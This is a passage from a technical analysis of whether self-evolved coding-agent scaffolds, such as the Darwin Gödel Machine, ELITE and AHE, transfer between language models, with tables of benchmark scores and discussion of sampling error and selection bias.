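A ratio of 1 means the scaffold adds as many points on the target as on the source, 0 means it adds nothing on the target, and a negative ratio means it lowers the target's score. In the constructed example of the four-cell comparison, the scaffold added 15 points on the source and 5 on the target, so the ratio is 0.33.

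The ratio is easy to misread when the two models start from different scores. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a scaffold evolved on a weaker Qwen model raised that model's score from 29.2% to 78.0% and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's from 84.4% to 93.6%. The ratio of Gemini's gain to Qwen's is 9.2/48.8, or 0.19. Gemini had only 15.6 points left to gain, so the ratio could not have exceeded 0.32 even if Gemini had solved every task, and the low ratio doesn't show that the scaffold barely transfers.

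A second measure corrects for this by asking what share of the remaining failures the scaffold removes:

F = [S(m, h₁) − S(m, h₀)] / [100 − S(m, h₀)],

calculated separately for each model. The table adds a second case, from *StarHarness* (2026), which evolved a scaffold with GPT-5.4 and tested it on GPT-5.5 using a benchmark called ITBench.

| | Source model | Target model | Transfer ratio | Failures removed, source | Failures removed, target |
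|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* | 29.2 → 78.0 | 84.4 → 93.6 | 0.19 | 69% | 59% |
| *StarHarness* | 40.0 → 75.0 | 50.8 → 78.7 | 0.80 | 58% | 57% |

One scaffold transfers four times as well as the other when measured by the ratio, but both remove nearly as large a share of failures on the target model as on the source model.

The share has its own weaknesses. If the seed already solves 57 of 60 tasks, only three failures remain, so a single task changes the share by 33 percentage points. Some failures may also come from broken tasks that no agent can solve. Reporting all four scores is best because readers can then calculate either measure.

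A target model may be too weak to solve the tasks with any scaffold, in which case the transfer gain will be close to zero however good the scaffold is. But a low seed score doesn't prove this. In *Reinforcement Building*, the small Gemma-4-E4B solved 4.8% of the tasks with the seed and 40.8% with its native scaffold. If a scaffold from another model had left it at 5%, the likely explanation would have been a poor fit between that scaffold and Gemma. A very low seed score can also mean that the seed works badly with the target, which makes the transfer gain look larger.

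### Sampling error

If an agent solves a fraction p of n tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the kind of work the claim is about, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The difference between two independent scores with similar p has a standard error √2 times as large. In points:

| Score | Tasks | One score | Unpaired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 200 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

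A difference should be about twice its standard error before it counts as evidence of an effect. On 60 tasks, this means a gain of about 17 points. Detecting a 5-point gain at scores near 50% would take about 800 tasks, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Many published transfer gains are smaller than 5 points. In *SelfSearch* (2026), four evolved scaffolds beat their seeds on target models by 1.6 to 4.2 points, with scores around 80%. At that score level, an unpaired difference has a standard error of 4 points even with 200 tasks.

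Both scaffolds attempt the same tasks, so variation in task difficulty affects both scores alike. Comparing the scaffolds task by task removes this variation, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using such question-level differences. Only tasks on which the scaffolds get different results then contribute to the error. If their results differ on a fraction q of the n tasks and the gain is d, the standard error of the gain is √((q − d²)/n).

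Suppose the seed solves 39 of 60 tasks and the evolved scaffold solves 45. The evolved scaffold solves nine tasks that the seed doesn't, and the seed solves three that the evolved scaffold doesn't. They therefore disagree on a fraction q = 0.2 of the tasks, and the gain is d = 0.1. The standard error is 5.6 points, compared with 8.3 from the unpaired formula, but the 10-point gain is still less than twice the standard error. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 320 tasks instead of 800. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to comparing three scaffolds at once, such as seed, transferred and native.

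Some disagreement between scaffolds is chance. In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, one scaffold running DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 90% of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 67% in all four. The outcome therefore varied between identical attempts on about 20 tasks. Averaging several attempts per task reduces this noise, but only adding more tasks reduces the uncertainty about whether the chosen tasks are typical. Tian and colleagues used four attempts per task on 48 tasks and treated differences below 3.5 points as noise.

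A simple check is to run the seed agent twice and compare the scores. If the two runs differ by 5 points, a 5-point transfer gain may be only run-to-run variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test that compares two samples from the same model.

The ratio of transfer gain to source gain is noisier than either gain because it divides one uncertain number by another. For example, a transfer gain of 10 points and a source gain of 15, each with a standard error of 5.6, give a ratio of 0.67. The ratio's standard error is about 0.45 if the two errors are independent, so the data would be compatible with both no transfer and full transfer.

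These errors all concern one scaffold, so they are the right ones for someone deciding whether to use it. A claim about a *method*, such as "scaffolds from HGM transfer", needs a different calculation, with the whole evolution run as the unit of replication, because a second run of the same search would have produced a different scaffold. Testing one scaffold on five models and 200 tasks gives a thousand results per round of attempts, but only one example of what the method produces.

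### Selection bias

The winning candidate's score in a search is partly due to luck, and the effect of luck is likely to be larger when there are more candidates or when each one attempts fewer tasks. The winner's score therefore tends to fall on a fresh run.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. They held back 600 questions from the loop. When the loop used 16 questions to choose between instructions, the winning instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those 16 than on the held-back questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The instructions were short and covered classification and arithmetic, so the sizes may not carry over to scaffolds for coding agents, but the mechanism applies to any loop that keeps what scores best.

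The bias inflates the measured gain on the original model, which is the denominator of the transfer ratio, so transfer looks worse than it is. In one experiment, GEPA, a program that optimizes prompts, used 16 questions to choose a prompt for a classification task. GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. If that prompt also added 19.2 points on another model, the transfer would be complete, but a ratio based on GEPA's own scores would be 0.49.

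Before calculating the ratio, the team should score the seed and the winner again on the source model. Shah and Li (2026) show in *Holdout Best-of-N* that, for a simpler selection problem, one fresh score of the winner is enough for an unbiased estimate. An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, the average bias disappeared, but single estimates were off by about 6 points.

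Fresh runs on the *same* tasks remove only the effect of lucky scores. A search can also fit its scaffold to particular tasks, for instance by adding a hint that happens to solve one of them. The hint will help another model too, so it inflates the transfer gain as well as the source gain. *HarnessCompass* (2026) moved a scaffold from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found a gain of 8.0 points on the tasks used in the search but only 3.4 on the others. The gain on the other tasks is the better estimate of what a user would get on new work, and a report should give the two gains separately.

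### ELITE's two-way exchange

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) combines much of this in one design. It introduces ELITE, a search that uses no benchmark scores. In each generation, the agent proposes seven changes to its own code and implements each one separately, starting from the same parent. Automatic checks discard versions that don't run. The agent then reads the remaining versions, picks the changes that work together, and writes them into a single child. If the child passes stricter checks, it becomes the next parent, regardless of its benchmark scores.

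They ran ELITE, the DGM and HGM on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus. On each model, all three searches began from the same seed, and the same model solved the tasks and wrote the changes. The DGM and HGM were guided by 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Afterwards, the team froze the scaffolds and tested them on those 60 tasks and on 50 each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which no search had used. These are the scores of each scaffold on the model it evolved on, in percent:

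| | DeepSeek: Pro | Verified | Polyglot | Qwen: Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 33.3 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 48.3 | 54.0 | 58.0 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

On DeepSeek, the DGM and HGM gained 27 to 28 points on the 60 Pro tasks that guided them and almost nothing on Verified or Polyglot. ELITE, which did not use Pro scores, also gained far more on Pro (25.6 points) than on Verified (9.3) or Polyglot (5.3), so Pro probably had more failures that a better scaffold could fix. Fitting to the 60 tasks may explain the rest of the gap for the DGM and HGM. If it does, transfer ratios based on Pro would be biased for those two but not for ELITE.

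The team then gave each scaffold to the other model without further evolution. On Qwen, ELITE's DeepSeek scaffold did better than the transferred DGM and HGM scaffolds on all three benchmarks. In the other direction, ELITE's Qwen scaffold came first or second on each benchmark. The paper plots the exchange scores and discusses them by rank, but the best of three transferred scaffolds could still be worse than the seed. To have a positive transfer gain on Qwen, a transferred scaffold has to beat the scores in the first row of the table, which are 33.3, 48.0 and 50.0. The last three rows serve as native references.

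Ren, Rong and colleagues treat a full evolution run as the unit of replication, but they did not repeat every method equally. Each method had three runs on DeepSeek. On Qwen, ELITE had three and the DGM and HGM had one each, because repeating either of them takes about 800 more task evaluations. HGM's three DeepSeek scaffolds scored 68%, 62% and 66% on Verified, where the seed scored 64%, so a single run could have shown a gain of 4 points or a loss of 2. The test sets are also small. On Qwen, the DGM leads ELITE on Pro by less than three tasks. All 50 Verified tasks come from two projects, Django and Sphinx, and tasks from one project tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the simple formula gives.

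The exchange also changes both the model whose failures shaped the scaffold and the model that wrote it. If a scaffold from DeepSeek's search does well on Qwen, its edits may be general, or DeepSeek may write better code than Qwen. Using the same model to modify the scaffolds in both searches would separate these explanations.

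## The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer results

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran transfer tests on the winning scaffolds from both of their DGM runs. For SWE-bench they used 200 tasks, and for Polyglot the full benchmark, which has 225 exercises according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page. Each run's source model served as a target for the other run's scaffold. The third model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 as the successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores and gains are in percent and percentage points:

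| Benchmark | Solving model | Seed | Evolved | Gain | Transfer ratio | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), source | 20.0 | 50.0 | +30.0 | | 38% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | +10.0 | 0.33 | 13% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | +40.5 | 1.35 | 50% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, source | 14.2 | 30.7 | +16.5 | | 19% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0 | 33.3 | +1.3 | 0.08 | 2% |
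| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | +1.2 | 0.07 | 2% |

The two Polyglot transfer gains are the same size. Each is three exercises out of 225, and the ratios differ only because of rounding.

On SWE-bench, the three models scored within 4 points of each other with the seed scaffold but were spread over 26.5 points with the evolved one. On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold narrowed the spread from 21.4 points to 6.1. The SWE-bench run seems to have removed an obstacle that held all three models back, though o3-mini benefited much less. The Polyglot run mostly brought o3-mini up to about where the Claude models already were.

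### Gains on SWE-bench

With 200 tasks, each SWE-bench gain has a standard error of about 4.5 points by the unpaired formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain is nine times that, so chance can't explain it. The gain for o3-mini, from 46 tasks solved to 66, is 2.2 times its standard error. This is reasonable evidence that the gain is real, but it could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 points.

A task-by-task comparison would probably narrow this range. If the evolved scaffold solved 30 tasks that the seed missed and failed 10 that the seed solved, the standard error would fall to 3.1 points. Zhang, Hu and colleagues released the model logs from the paper's experiments, so readers can make this comparison without running any model.

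The transfer ratio is 0.33 for o3-mini, with a standard error of about 0.16, and 1.35 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a standard error of about 0.25. The o3-mini ratio is therefore clearly below 1, while the Claude ratio is compatible with 1. Both ratios may be a little low because the winner's 50.0% may be partly luck. If a fresh run of the winner scored 47%, the ratios would be 0.37 and 1.50.

The transfer tests used the same 200 tasks as the search, and o1 saw the hidden tests for failed tasks when it proposed edits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign that the scaffold had memorized particular tests. The tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects (153 from Django, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from Astropy), so the standard errors understate the uncertainty about performance on Python projects in general.

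For the two Claude models, the paper gives all four cells needed to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's:

| | Seed scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Scaffold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0 | 50.0 | +30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | +40.5 |
| Model gain | −1.0 | +9.5 | |

The scaffold accounts for most of the total 39.5-point rise, whichever change is counted first. If the scaffold changes first, it accounts for 30.0 points and the model for 9.5. If the model changes first, it accounts for −1.0 and the scaffold for 40.5. A team that had switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet during the run and reported the whole rise as self-improvement would have made a methodological mistake, but its figure would have been off by at most 9.5 points.

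The evolved scaffold appears to help the newer model 10.5 points more than the older one, but the standard error of that difference is 6.3 points, so the true difference could be zero.

It is also unclear whether all four cells use the same tasks. The seed scored too low on the first 60 tasks to advance to the full 200 under the search's rules, so its 20.0% could be 12 of 60 or 40 of 200. The seed's scores with the other two models, 19.0% and 23.0%, must come from the larger set, because neither is a whole number of tasks out of 60.

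The 60 tasks and the 200 tasks have quite different mixes of projects, with Sphinx making up 42% of the 60 but only 12.5% of the 200. If the source model's seed score comes from the 60, the −1.0 in the table compares two models on different sets of tasks, and the source gain of 30.0, on which both transfer ratios depend, is less reliable. The 9.5 and the 40.5 would not be affected. The released code includes the seed's SWE-bench logs, so counting the tasks in them should show which set was used.

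Surprisingly, the newer Claude did no better than the older one with the seed, probably because the seed's file editor can only overwrite whole files. Even a stronger model has to write out an entire long source file to change one line. During the search, a scaffold that replaced the overwrite command with exact text replacement scored 40.5%, while another that kept the command and added options for finer edits scored only 23.3%. The two scaffolds may differ in other ways, but this suggests that a good editing tool raised scores a lot.

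Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) was capable of more than 20%, since it solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with OpenHands, a human-designed open-source scaffold. That is about as many as it solved with the DGM's evolved scaffold. So the evolved scaffold gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a competent set of tools that the seed lacked. The test doesn't show whether the evolved scaffold would beat OpenHands on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

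The same tools helped o3-mini much less. They removed only 13% of its failures, so having less room to improve doesn't explain the small gain. Claude wrote the edits in response to its own failures, and they may suit its way of working. o3-mini may also be too weak to make full use of a longer workflow. Because o3-mini differs from Claude in both family and ability, we can't tell from one test which difference matters.

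Of the four transfers in the paper, only the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed within a model family, and only it had a ratio near or above 1. This is what one would expect if scaffolds transfer better within families. But both low Polyglot ratios come from a single scaffold, so the pattern is based on very few independent examples.

### Gains on Polyglot

On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) from 72 exercises solved to 75 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 80 to 83. The standard error of each gain is about 4.5 points, or ten exercises. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 10, so they don't show that the scaffold helps either model. Comparing the two scaffolds exercise by exercise would reduce the standard error, but even if the seed and the evolved scaffold disagreed on only a fifth of the exercises,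 it would still be 3 points, more than twice the gain.

These scores are evidence against full transfer. The gain on o3-mini is about 15 points larger than on either Claude model, a difference of roughly 2.5 standard errors.

The source gain of 16.5 points also comes from the full benchmark, so selection bias can't explain the gap. The scaffold helped o3-mini on exercises beyond the 50 that guided the search. On those 50, the seed had solved 7 and the winner 19. If those results were the same in the full run, the number solved among the other 175 exercises doubled from 25 to 50.

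Changing the model raised the score about as much as the whole evolution run did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) solved 72 exercises (32.0%) with the unmodified seed, while o3-mini solved 69 (30.7%) with the scaffold produced by 80 iterations. The three-exercise difference could be due to chance, but anyone free to choose the model could have matched the run's result by changing that one setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) also wrote all the edits in that run.

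If a developer had moved from o3-mini with the seed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) with the evolved scaffold, the score would have risen 19.1 points, from 14.2% to 33.3%. If the scaffold is changed first, it accounts for 16.5 points and the model for 2.6. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 17.8 points and the scaffold for 1.3. Because the order determines which change is credited with nearly all of the gain, the first and last scores alone would provide almost no evidence about the scaffold's effect. The evolved scaffold is still useful to a team that has to stay with o3-mini, since it doubles that model's score, even though it adds little to Claude's.

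### Why the Polyglot gain stayed with o3-mini

The evolved Polyglot scaffold makes up to three attempts at each exercise, each from a clean copy of the code. After an attempt, it runs the test command for the exercise's language. If the tests pass, it stops. Otherwise, it puts a summary of the results into the next prompt. These can't be the benchmark's hidden tests, because the agent never sees those results. A later change to the scaffold sorts the test output into passed and failed tests, lists error messages, and adds advice such as fixing runtime errors before working on failed tests. The new file editor can show part of a file, replace or insert text, and undo an edit.

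The edits may not have transferred because they fix weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models don't share. A scaffold that runs the tests and sends the model back to work helps a model that would otherwise submit its first draft untested much more than one that already tests and revises its code. The seed scaffold's command line is enough for a model to do this itself. This explanation fits the seed scores, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) solved more than twice as many exercises as o3-mini. It would be easy to check by counting in the logs how often each model ran tests in the seed scaffold before it finished.

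The type of task may explain why better tools helped Claude so much on SWE-bench but not on Polyglot. An editor that overwrites whole files is hardly a handicap for single-file Polyglot exercises. If the file editor was the main thing holding Claude back on SWE-bench, the Polyglot run had no comparable obstacle to remove.

Another possibility is that the scaffold passed on knowledge from the modifying model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) may have written its own working habits into the code, such as running the tests, reading the errors and trying again, so that o3-mini had to follow them. The scaffold would then bring o3-mini closer to Claude's level but add little to Claude itself. The scores are consistent with this, since o3-mini ended at 30.7% and Claude started at 32.0%. But the similarity could be a coincidence, and some of the knowledge may have come from o1, which chose what to change.

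This can't fully explain how the DGM works, because in the SWE-bench run Claude wrote the edits for itself and its score rose by 30 points. A model can therefore write useful procedures and tools that it doesn't already have. Claude also wrote the Polyglot scaffold but solved only three more exercises with it, which counts against the simpler idea that a scaffold suits whichever model wrote it.

The knowledge explanation and the weakness explanation overlap, because an edit that draws on Claude's knowledge could also fix a weakness of o3-mini. Repeating the Polyglot run with o3-mini writing its own edits could separate them. If the score rose about as much, Claude's knowledge wasn't needed. If it rose much less, the original run partly transferred skill from a stronger model to a weaker one, and "self-improvement" would be a poor name for that part.

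It is less likely that the Claude models had little room left to improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed 142 of the 225 exercises with the evolved scaffold. Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* lists a score of 64.9% for the same model in Aider, the open-source coding agent whose developer maintains the Polyglot leaderboard. The conditions were easier there, because Aider gives the model a second attempt after showing it the results of the failed tests, which the DGM experiments didn't allow, and the model had a budget of 32,000 tokens for thinking. Even so, the 28-point gap makes it unlikely that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near its limit at 36.8%.

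A narrower version of this explanation could still be true. Perhaps Claude needs real test results or more thinking time to solve the remaining exercises, and no scaffold change allowed by the DGM's rules would help. Running the DGM on Polyglot with Claude as the solving model would produce a native scaffold that could test this.

The most likely explanation is that the run mostly got o3-mini to test and revise its work, which the Claude models were already doing well enough. The published scores don't establish this or show how much of the change came from Claude.

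### The claim that the gains generalize

Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the DGM's improvements "generalize across FMs" (foundation models) and aren't closely tied to the model used in the run. In the appendix, they draw this conclusion directly from the two Polyglot transfers. In its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI called the improvements "fundamental and broadly transferable" and contrasted them with "model-specific tricks". The only model transfers the company discusses in the announcement's text are the two on SWE-bench.

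The conclusion is reasonable for SWE-bench. The scaffold helped a newer model from the same family at least about as much as it helped the source model, and it probably helped a model from another company about a third as much. The Polyglot scores don't support the conclusion. Almost all of the gain disappeared on both target models, as we would expect if the scaffold were tightly coupled to o3-mini. All four transfer gains are positive, but a gain of three exercises with a standard error of ten could easily have been negative.

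The claim is also about the DGM as a method, but the model-transfer tests cover only one evolved scaffold per benchmark. Testing the best scaffolds from the other two Polyglot runs on one Claude model would take 450 exercise attempts and would show whether the weak transfer was specific to the scaffold already tested.

The paper's other transfer test changes the programming language and keeps the model fixed. A version of the DGM that searched using only Python exercises produced a scaffold that did about as well on the other Polyglot languages as one evolved on all the languages, and much better than the seed. This is good evidence that the edits weren't specific to Python, but it doesn't show whether they work with another model. The DGM did worse at transferring between benchmarks in the ELITE comparison, where its gain on DeepSeek didn't carry over from SWE-bench Pro to the other two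 benchmarks.

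## Later transfer tests in which the gain carried over

Researchers were moving automatically designed agents between models before the DGM existed. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune, who later worked on the DGM, had GPT-4 write new agents as code, starting from a few hand-designed ones. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 during the search. The researchers then ran the three best agents from a search on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, with GPT-4, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. These agents generally still outperformed the hand-designed ones, and the best solved nearly half the puzzles with Claude Sonnet.

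This comparison is set up correctly, since the old and new agents ran on the same target model. But these agents were short programs that combined several model calls to answer one question, and part of their lead probably came from the extra computation, which helps most models. The 2026 tests instead involve agents that use tools over many steps.

### Five tests from 2026

Unlike HGM's test on GPT-5, these five ran the seed as well as the evolved scaffold on the target model.

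*Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE) starts with a seed whose only tool is a command line. GPT-5.4 at high effort solved the tasks, diagnosed the failures and wrote the edits. After ten rounds, the score on Terminal-Bench 2 had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. The team tested the result on five "alternate bases", but two of these are GPT-5.4 itself at medium and extra-high effort. The other three are models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google.

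In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also started from a bare command line and GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning switched off. They used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for the search and rejected any edit that named a particular task, test or function from the code under repair. They then ran the frozen scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 500 tasks.

In *SelfSearch*, the agent gets no benchmark scores during the search. It edits itself using records of its own earlier editing sessions, including failed commands and clumsy workarounds. The seed is adapted from the DGM's. Each search produced two scaffolds, one from a "capability" lineage, in which the agent was told to build missing tools, and one from an "adaptive" lineage, in which it was told to get better at changing its approach. GPT-5.6 Sol or DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the edits, and a smaller model from the same family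 (GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek V4 Flash) solved the benchmark tasks afterwards. No solving model took part in the search, so the table below lists the smaller model as the source.

In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) evolved only a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when needed. They started with Claude Code without the skill. They evolved skills for six benchmarks with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, swapped the skills between the two models, and scored them on tasks that the evolution hadn't used.

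*Group-Evolving Agents* (GEA; Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) changed the DGM's search to let separate lineages learn from one another, as the later Mendel Gödel Machine also does. Two parents at a time pool their code changes, logs and test results, and each then writes its own child. Weng and colleagues ran several GPT and Claude models in both the best scaffold and the initial one.

Scores and gains are in percent and percentage points. The gain on the source model is in brackets after its name.

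| Study | Source model | Target model | Tasks | Seed → evolved on target | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | GPT-5.4 high (+7.3) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89 | 51.7 → 61.8 | +10.1 | 1.38 |
| | | Qwen-3.6-Plus | 89 | 56.2 → 62.5 | +6.3 | 0.86 |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89 | 36.5 → 41.6 | +5.1 | 0.70 |
| | | GPT-5.4 medium | 89 | | +2.3 | 0.32 |
| | | GPT-5.4 extra-high | 89 | | +2.3 | 0.32 |
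| HarnessCompass | GPT-5.4 (+9.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 70.0 → 73.8 | +3.8 | 0.41 |
| *SelfSearch*, capability | GPT-5.6 Luna (+2.5) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 120 | 81.7 → 83.3 | +1.6 | 0.67 |
| adaptive | GPT-5.6 Luna (0.0) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 120 | 81.7 → 85.0 | +3.3 | undefined |
| capability | DeepSeek V4 Flash (+5.0) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 120 | 75.0 → 79.2 | +4.2 | 0.83 |
| adaptive | DeepSeek V4 Flash (+5.0) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 120 | 75.0 → 76.7 | +1.7 | 0.33 |
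| Zhao and colleagues | GLM-5.2 (+7.6) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | six test sets | | +4.2 on average | 0.55 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (+9.5) | GLM-5.2 | six test sets | | +4.2 on average | 0.44 |
| GEA | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | GPT and Claude models | SWE-bench Verified, Polyglot | scores in a chart | positive on every model | |

GEA has no transfer ratio because its solving model changed during the search. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the tasks for the first 20 iterations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last 10. Weng and colleagues attribute the switch to their budget. GEA's reported rise from 20.0% to 71.0% spans the switch, so an unknown part of it comes from the better model. Their DGM baseline, run on a matching schedule, reached 56.7%, so comparing the two methods is fairer than comparing GEA's scores before and after the search.

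### Which gains exceed sampling error

The standard error of a paired comparison depends on how often the two scaffolds get different results on the same task. *SelfSearch* gives enough detail to calculate this rate for its untransferred scaffolds against the seed. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 90 of the 120 tasks with the seed and 93 with the capability scaffold. The two sets had 86 tasks in common, so the results differed on 11 tasks, or 9%. The rate was 10% in the other three pairs on this benchmark and 19% to 25% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

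If the transferred scaffolds disagreed with the seed about as often, each of the four *SelfSearch* gains has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The gains are two, four, five and two tasks. The largest is 4.2 points, or 1.5 standard errors, so none of them would be convincing alone.

If the compared results disagreed on 20% to 25% of tasks, AHE's gains would have standard errors of about 5 points. The DeepSeek gain would then be about twice its standard error, and the Qwen and Gemini gains 1.0 to 1.3 times theirs. Averaging several attempts per task would make these errors somewhat smaller. The gain at each of the other effort settings amounts to only two tasks.

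The HarnessCompass transfer is a borderline case. On the 450 tasks outside the search, the gain on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.4 points. That would be 2.3 standard errors if the scaffolds disagreed on 10% of these tasks, but only 1.6 if they disagreed on 20%. On the source model, the same scaffold gained 8.8 points on these tasks, a clear gain under either assumption. The transfer ratio on unseen tasks is 0.39, about the same as on all 500.

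The skills study has the strongest statistical evidence because it covers many separate cases. These are the gains over the agent without a skill, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2, transferred | GLM-5.2, native | DeepSeek, transferred | DeepSeek, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | +1.0 | +5.7 | +4.5 | +9.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench2 | +6.0 | +6.7 | +3.9 | +10.1 |
| SealQA | +3.5 | +8.2 | −3.3 | +7.6 |
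| LiveMathBench | +2.8 | +4.7 | +11.7 | +9.2 |
| SWE-Pro | +3.3 | +8.2 | +2.6 | +6.3 |
| AutomationBench | +8.4 | +12.1 | +5.8 | +14.6 |
| Mean | +4.2 | +7.6 | +4.2 | +9.5 |

Zhao and colleagues give the ratio of training to test tasks (2 to 7) but not the size of each test set, so we can't calculate the error of a single cell. We can instead use the spread between cells to estimate the error of the average gain. The 12 transferred gains have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 3.7, so the standard error of the mean is about 1.1. The two models share their test tasks, but averaging their gains on each benchmark and treating the six benchmarks as the units gives nearly the same error. The average gain is almost four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

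The native skill beat the transferred one in 11 of the 12 cases. On average, a transferred skill provided 55% of the benefit of the model's own skill for GLM-5.2 and 44% for DeepSeek. About half of the benefit seems to depend on evolving the skill with the model that will use it. The share varies a lot between benchmarks, from nearly all on spreadsheets with GLM-5.2 to below zero on SealQA with DeepSeek.

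### Larger gains across families

In the DGM's SWE-bench test, the scaffold transferred best within a model family. *Agentic Harness Engineering* reports the opposite, with an average gain of 7.2 points on the three models from other companies, compared with 2.3 points on GPT-5.4 at the other two effort settings. The team suggests that weaker models depend more on the coordination built into the scaffold, while a stronger model does this coordination without the scaffold's help.

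The scores support this only weakly. Of the three outside models, Gemini had the lowest seed score and the smallest gain. The source model had the highest seed score and gained more than Gemini or Qwen. The scaffold removed the largest share of failures for GPT-5.4 at high effort (24%), followed by DeepSeek (21%), Qwen (14%) and Gemini (8%). The 5-point difference between the outside models and the other effort settings is also about as large as its standard error.

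The small gains within the family may be due to the one-hour time limit, which suited GPT-5.4 at high effort. At extra-high effort, more attempts ran past the limit and counted as failures. Medium effort leaves more time per step but makes the model less capable. Both settings use the same weights as the source, so this comparison doesn't measure how well a scaffold would transfer to the next GPT model.

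A more serious problem with all five AHE gains is that the transfer test used the same 89 tasks as the search, so edits fitted to those tasks could inflate the gains. On a new benchmark, the 500-task SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold scored 75.6% with its source model, GPT-5.4, against the seed's 75.2%. That is a difference of two tasks, though the scaffold also used 12% fewer tokens. It would therefore be optimistic to expect the scaffold to add 5 to 10 points on new tasks with a different model.

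HarnessCompass and the skills study are better on this point because both report gains on tasks outside the search. *SelfSearch* used no benchmark tasks in its search, so its scaffolds can't have been fitted to the test in this way.

### The edits that carried over

The teams describe similar edits, most of which deal with ordinary difficulties in using a computer through text.

**Editing tools.** The *SelfSearch* seed inherited the DGM's whole-file editor. Both searches soon added exact text replacement, the same fix the DGM had found, and the evolved agents used it on 93% to 100% of the SWE-bench tasks. Later changes stopped the editor from altering tabs and line endings. The editing problem seems to affect newer models less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) solved only 20% of its tasks with the DGM's seed, but the *SelfSearch* models already solved 75% and 82% with a similar editor, so they had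 much less room to improve. The comparison is rough because the seeds and task sets differ.

Long outputs fill the model's context and can hide the useful part. The *SelfSearch* agents added tools to view selected lines and to search with limited output. One version of the DeepSeek search tool shortened long lines by keeping only their beginnings and ends, which sometimes removed the matching text in the middle. Agents in the other lineage found this problem in the session records and centred the excerpt on the match. Agents used these tools less than the editor, viewing line ranges on 29% to 42% of all tasks and using the search tool on 8% to 26%.

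In one AHE task, the agent had to recover a damaged database. It guessed the missing values, checked only that the output had 11 rows, and submitted. The search then added general instructions to reread the task's requirements and check what the grader would check, and the agent then passed. In another task, the agent rendered a correct image but deleted it while tidying up. This happened in both attempts, even though the prompt already advised against this kind of mistake. The search then changed the command-line tool to block commands that would delete a file the agent had verified, and both attempts passed in the next round.

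**Retries and recovery.** AHE's command-line tool gained a time limit for each call and a hint to run slow jobs in the background after a timeout. The *SelfSearch* agents added instructions for revising a plan after an action fails. The skills study keeps such advice in a separate component called Experience.

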